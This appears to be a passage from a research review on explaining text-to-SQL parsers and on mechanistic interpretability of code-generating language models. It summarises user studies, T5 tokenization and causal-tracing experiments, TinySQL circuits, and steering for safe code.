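Some related studies include a comparison without explanations. Ning and colleagues gave 26 people incorrect SQL queries from a parser and asked them to fix the errors. They succeeded 55 per cent of the time when they could only edit the query, 56 per cent with a step-by-step explanation, 60 per cent with a diagram of the query and 53 per cent with MISP, which Yao had developed to ask users about uncertain decisions. The differences were not significant (p = 0.82).

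This study tested repair, and most of the participants knew at least some SQL, so it does not directly fill the gap. Ning and colleagues also counted a task as done without help if the participant ignored the tool provided. Experts ignored the explanations and diagrams more often than novices did, which probably made the unaided condition look better than it was.

Outside databases, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) compares people who saw only an AI prediction with people who also saw a language model's explanation of it. The explanations appeared to make people rely on the AI more, but did not make their decisions more accurate. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations improved people's use of advice overall, but not by helping them catch errors. People overrode incorrect advice 40.0 per cent of the time without explanations and 37.7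 per cent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

These results fit the pattern in the SQL study's high group, where people accepted more answers, both right and wrong, when given more explanation. If an AI system is usually right, persuading people to accept more of its answers can raise their score without making them better at spotting its mistakes. If a parser is right only 57 per cent of the time, accepting more of its answers raises the score little.

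More faithful explanations may not be enough to help people spot wrong answers. In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, Virk and Liu (2025) showed 10 marketing and sales professionals plain-English accounts of data analyses by a language model. Virk and Liu had checked the accounts against the code and corrected any mismatches. They warned participants that the AI often made mistakes and offered a bonus to those who found the most. The participants still missed many serious flaws, including some that required no technical knowledge to notice.

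In one task, the user wanted to know the effect of setting a price between $800 and $1,200, and the AI tested only $1,000. Five of the 10 participants noticed. When Virk and Liu laid out the analysis in separate steps for a new group, eight of nine noticed. When they also listed alternatives for each step, four of nine did. The samples are tiny, and the layout made little difference to how often people noticed most other flaws, but this example suggests that extra information can distract people from a simple mistake.

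SQLucid produced more encouraging results. It explains a query in plain English, highlights how the user's words correspond to parts of the SQL, and lets the user edit the explanation to correct the query. Ipeirotis and Zheng (2025), in *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases*, report that in a study of 30 participants, people completed 85 per cent of their tasks correctly with SQLucid, compared with 67 per cent with an earlier step-by-step tool and 56 per cent with MISP. Novices also came closer to the level of experts. SQLucid's highlights help a reader check what the query will do, whereas LERG_S estimates which words influenced the parser when it generated the query. The highlights are probably more useful to someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right.

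## What did later work find by changing the parser and looking inside language models?

Rai, Wang and two colleagues (2023) published a second paper on T5 parsers in the same year as their attribution study. *Improving Generalization in Language Model-Based Text-to-SQL Semantic Parsing* is about making the parsers more accurate where they are weak. Parsers do worse on databases about unfamiliar subjects, and they struggle with compositional generalization, which means handling new combinations of parts that were each seen in training. For example, if the training data includes one question that counts the heads of a department and another that counts people over 56, a parser should be able to handle "how many heads of the departments are older than 56", but it often can't.

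Yao's website in 2024 listed explaining models that generate code and studying the effect of tokenization together, as earlier work on interpretability.

### Cleaner tokens and marked boundaries

T5 learned the meanings of ordinary English words during pretraining, but its tokenizer can split database names in the middle of a word. If it splits `pet_age` into "pe", "t_a" and "ge", the parser can hardly use what T5 learned about "pet" and "age". Such splits also make attributions harder to read, since a score for "t_a" doesn't belong to any one word. Rai, Wang and colleagues made these splits happen less often by putting spaces around underscores and dots, which turns `pet_age` into `pet _ age`, and by spelling out SQL keywords, so that `avg` became `average`.

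Their other technique puts numbered markers around matching parts of the question and the query. In the example about heads of departments, one pair of markers surrounds "How many heads of the departments" in the question and `select count (head.*)` in the query. A second pair surrounds "are older than 56?" and `where head.age > 56`.

They trained T5-base on Spider and tested it on Spider's development set and on Spider-CG, which Gan and colleagues made by recombining parts of Spider questions. The hardest split of Spider-CG adds part of one question to another and uses databases not in the training data. All the T5 parsers generated NatSQL, a simplified form of SQL that is closer to English, and a program converted it to SQL for scoring.

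| Exact match (%) | Spider development set | Added parts, familiar databases | Added parts, new databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 64.6 | 60.2 | 45.0 |
| with preprocessing | 71.8 | 65.2 | 54.2 |
| with markers | 64.4 | 69.8 | 53.5 |
| with both | 69.4 | 71.1 | 61.0 |
| with preprocessing and attention supervision | 69.4 | 62.3 | 56.3 |

Adding spaces and spelling out keywords raised accuracy on Spider by about seven points. In 50 development examples, the researchers counted 243 places where the tokenizer had split text badly, and preprocessing fixed 140 of them. The markers helped only with new combinations. On Spider's own questions, adding them to the preprocessing lowered accuracy from 71.8 to 69.4 per cent. With markers, the parser invented columns or misspelled values more often, perhaps because the markers covered the question but not the schema.

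The markers also require someone to divide each question into parts first. Earlier researchers had done this for Spider with a syntactic parser and manual annotation. On another dataset, of calendar requests and similar commands, the method for finding the boundaries between parts needed the correct output, which a parser in use would not have. The 2.6-point gain on that dataset therefore shows what markers could add if another program found the boundaries reliably without it.

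The attribution study counted 80 per cent of its explanations of correct predictions as compositional, but T5-base, a similar parser, scored 45.0 per cent on the hardest split, where both the combinations and the databases were new.

The last row of the table shows attention supervision, a more direct attempt to teach the parser which parts belong together. It trains the decoder's attention weights to follow the known matches between question and query. Compared with preprocessing alone, it gained about two points on the hardest split and lost between two and three on the other two sets in the table. Rai, Wang and colleagues suspect that it pushed all of T5's attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights in each layer) towards the same pattern, although different heads do different jobs. If so, averaging a layer's heads could also hide the ones that matter. The attribution study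 averaged them this way to turn attention into an explanation.

### Where the information goes

Shao and Nakashole (2024) studied the internals of a closely related parser in *On Linearizing Structured Data in Encoder-Decoder Language Models*. Their parser, UnifiedSKG's prefix-tuned T5-large, is a larger model than the one in the attribution study.

They used causal tracing, which alters a model's internal vectors. A researcher runs the parser normally and records its confidence in the correct next token. The researcher then runs it again with some vectors replaced by zeros and measures how far the confidence falls. A third run sets the same vectors to zero but restores one part of the model to its normal values. If the confidence recovers, that part held information the parser needed.

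The effect of erasing the question depends on where the researcher does it. The input embeddings represent the tokens before the encoder processes them, so erasing the question's embeddings removes the question from the whole computation. The encoder passes its final encodings to the decoder. Erasing the question's final encodings removes only the information still stored at the question's own positions.

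| Part of the input | Confidence in the correct column, embeddings erased | Confidence in the correct column, final encodings erased |
|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| The correct column's name | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| The rest of the schema | 0.90 | 0.98 |

These are averages over cases that the intact parser got right. The parser needs the question to choose a column, because confidence drops to 0.25 without it. But the decoder can do almost as well without the question's encodings, because the encoder has already moved the relevant information into the column's encoding. When Shao and Nakashole erased the question's embeddings and then restored only the correct column's final encoding, confidence reached 0.68. Restoring all the question's encodings instead raised it to only 0.57.

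For SQL keywords and operators, by contrast, erasing the question's final encodings cut the model's confidence to 0.43, so the decoder seems to take much of the query's structure directly from the question.

Attribution from the input cannot detect this movement, because LERG_S and the other methods that delete words compare only the model's input with its output. If deleting "seats" makes `capacity` less likely, "seats" gets the same score whether the decoder used the encoding of "seats" or the encoding of `capacity`. Decoder attention shows which encodings the decoder uses but not where their contents came from. Blocking the decoder's attention to the question left confidence in the correct column at 0.91, while blocking its attention to the column's own encoding cut confidence to 0.38. An attention map for a column name would therefore probably point to the schema even when the question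 had determined the choice.

Information from the question can also reach the parser's decoder by more than one route. The encoder can add it to the column representations, or the decoder can attend to the question directly. Blocking either route alone left confidence at about 0.91, and blocking both reduced it to 0.64. The encoder route mattered much more under another blocking method, which redistributes the remaining attention. Confidence then fell to 0.69 with that route blocked and to 0.30 with both blocked. Under either method, a researcher who tested only the decoder's route would wrongly conclude that the question hardly matters.

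Shao and Nakashole's results also support the idea that attention heads serve different functions. In the encoder's last layer, one head gave 73 per cent of its attention to the question when a column belonged in the query, and 6 per cent when it didn't. A simple classifier using attention weights from heads like this one identified the needed columns nearly as well as the full parser.

Their study is also relevant to the question behind the attribution study, which was why a model that writes SQL as a plain string can compete with parsers that build its structure explicitly. Shao and Nakashole trained small classifiers on T5's encodings alone to predict how two input items were related, such as whether two columns belonged to the same table. Accuracy was 86 per cent for the text-to-SQL parser, 84 per cent for T5 before any training on SQL, and 31 per cent for a T5 with random weights. Most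 of the parser's knowledge of these relations therefore came from pretraining.

T5 also seems to connect SQL with ordinary English. When the researchers stopped the decoder's upper layers from attending to the tokens already generated, the model produced conditions such as `WHERE year prior 1980` instead of the correct `WHERE year < 1980`.

These experiments don't fully answer the question. A classifier can find information in a model that the model never uses, and vectors of zeros are as unnatural as inputs with missing words. The study also covered only one architecture and one dataset.

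### Simpler data for finding circuits

A further step is to find the circuit for a task, meaning the set of internal components that carries it out. Harrasse, Quirke and colleagues (2025), in *TinySQL*, considered Spider too complex and noisy for this. They generated simpler data with 100,000 examples in each variant, and the queries become harder over five levels:

1. Select columns from one table.
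2. Sort the results.
3. Count, add up or average values.
4. Filter rows with a condition.
5. Join two tables.

They then trained models with 33 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters on parts of this data.

In the basic version, questions use the exact names of tables and columns. Harrasse and colleagues changed the names in either the question or the schema and found that their smallest model took table names from the schema and column names from the question. The model could copy column names without working out what the words meant, so the researchers made versions with synonyms, such as "earnings" for a column called `salary`. A parser trained on Spider could take the same shortcut, and highlights on matching words would look sensible even if the parser were only copying.

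To find circuits, the researchers estimated how much each connection inside the model affected the output. They kept the attention heads at the ends of the most important connections and disabled the other heads. For the simplest queries, the smallest model kept 85.4 per cent of its accuracy with 14 of its 32 heads. In the larger models, the selected heads recovered only 5 to 10 per cent. Keeping every layer that contained a selected head raised this to 71.6 per cent for the 500-million-parameter model, but this did little to isolate a mechanism because it kept 14 of the model's 24 layers.

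Harrasse and colleagues also looked for circuits with a second method, based on sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into features that are rarely active. They report that the two methods consistently agreed more than chance would predict. But in the first layer of the smallest model, the methods agreed more than chance in only three of four comparisons. In the fourth, the overlap was 70 per cent, compared with about 75 per cent for random circuits.

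TinySQL's evidence on the order of processing is more convincing because it fits what Shao and Nakashole found in T5. In TinySQL's models, SQL keywords became likely in earlier layers and table names in later ones. In T5, interfering with the decoder's lower layers mostly caused basic syntax errors such as unpaired brackets. Interfering with the upper layers damaged the syntax less and mainly affected the query's meaning.

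### From SQL to code in general

Yao's own research also moved in this direction, but away from SQL. In August 2023, Yao received a National Science Foundation (NSF) grant with Kevin Moran and Denys Poshyvanyk to study language models for source code. According to the press release *Moran and Yao to study interpretability for neural language models* (2023), the project aims to develop a framework for interpreting these models' predictions, for both the researchers who build AI programming tools and the engineers who use them. Daking Rai, who led both of the 2023 parser papers, also turned to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its output. According to Rai's website, the goal is to understand how language models work and use that knowledge to improve and control them.

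In the first of these studies, *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens to Explain Chain-of-Thought*, Rai and Yao (2024) looked for neurons in Llama2-7B that promote words and symbols related to arithmetic. One neuron, for example, makes "+", "plus" and "and" more likely. They identified 113 such neurons with GPT-4's help. Adding random noise to these neurons cut the model's accuracy on school maths problems from 16.83 to 4.54 per cent, while adding noise to the same number of randomly chosen neurons cut it to 11.37 per cent.

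This is the necessity test from the attribution study, applied to neurons instead of words, and it has a similar weakness because noise in random neurons also lowers accuracy. In Llama3-8B, noise in 10 to 20 random neurons cut accuracy from 45 to below 2 per cent, which makes the test almost useless for that model. Rai and Yao also concluded that the neurons were not sufficient for correct reasoning. When the worked examples in the prompt had the nonsense answer "Dawson", the neurons were active about as often as before, but accuracy fell to 7.58 per cent.

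The next study, *Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025), returned to an error that SQL parsers can also make, leaving a bracket open. It tested seven language models on closing the right number of parentheses in short lines of code. Many components of a model influence its choice of the next token, some reliably and others not, and the study found that errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. One attention head in CodeLlama-7b was almost always right, while the whole model averaged 96 per cent accuracy.

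They then strengthened the most reliable heads. GPT-2 XL never got three or four closing parentheses right, but strengthening 10 of its 1,200 heads raised its accuracy to about 100 per cent. PICARD prevents invalid SQL by checking the model's output, whereas this method uses what the model has already learned. However, every test question followed the same template as the training questions, with only the number changed, and Rai, Moran and colleagues acknowledge that such artificial data may exaggerate the benefit. On HumanEval, a standard programming test, strengthening 20 heads raised the score of one of three larger models by 5.5 percentage points and changed the other two scores by less than one point.

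Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, studied security rather than syntax. They compared two ways of finding the attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B that affect whether the model writes safe or vulnerable Python. One trains a classifier to tell safe code from vulnerable code using a head's activity. The other switches the head off and measures how much the model's preference for safe code changes. The two rankings had almost no correlation. For each of five types of vulnerability, the classifier ranked the head with the largest effect 64th or lower. This is a good reason to be cautious about any method that only shows where information can be read, including the classifiers in Shao and Nakashole's study. But Yan and Yao switched off only the classifier's top 256 of 1,024 heads, so they did not test whether the rankings agree across the whole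 model.

Yan and Yao used the heads with the largest effects to steer the model, adding one adjustment for safety and another for correctness as it generated code. The abstract gives an average fall of 26.9 percentage points in the rate of vulnerable code, although the five results in the paper average 26.1. The rate fell from 64.7 per cent to zero for one type of vulnerability but rose from 5.9 to 7.8 per cent for another. Yan and Yao chose the settings for these results on the test questions themselves, which tends to make a method look better than it is. When they chose settings on separate data, steering still improved the combined score for safety and correctness on four of the five types.

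In 2026 Yao received an NSF CAREER award, an early-career grant worth $674,100 over five years. According to George Mason University's *NSF CAREER award allows researcher to look under AI's hood*, the project will study how language models apply programming syntax, recall knowledge and reason while writing code, and how training shapes these processes. Yao's stated reasons are that people use language models every day with "very limited understanding of how they actually work", and that many interpretability methods are too inefficient for today's largest models. Yao also wants the research to be useful, and asks whether interpretability can "actually help us build better AI systems".

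Another aim of the project is to have AI do much of the interpretability work that researchers now often do by hand. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) tested this on 84 small models with known circuits. An AI agent examined each component, proposed an explanation of its function, and ran experiments to check that explanation. The known circuits gave the researchers correct answers to compare with the agent's explanations. Researchers in the attribution study had no such answers when they judged whether explanations were plausible.

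The best agent assigned 79 per cent of the components to the correct category out of five. Choosing the most common category every time would have scored 44 per cent. Another agent correctly described the overall task of 83 per cent of the circuits. The agents did less well at explaining in words what each component did, and the top score was 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually started with reasonable hypotheses. Most of their failures came later, when they planned incomplete tests, wrote code that didn't run or left the question unresolved.
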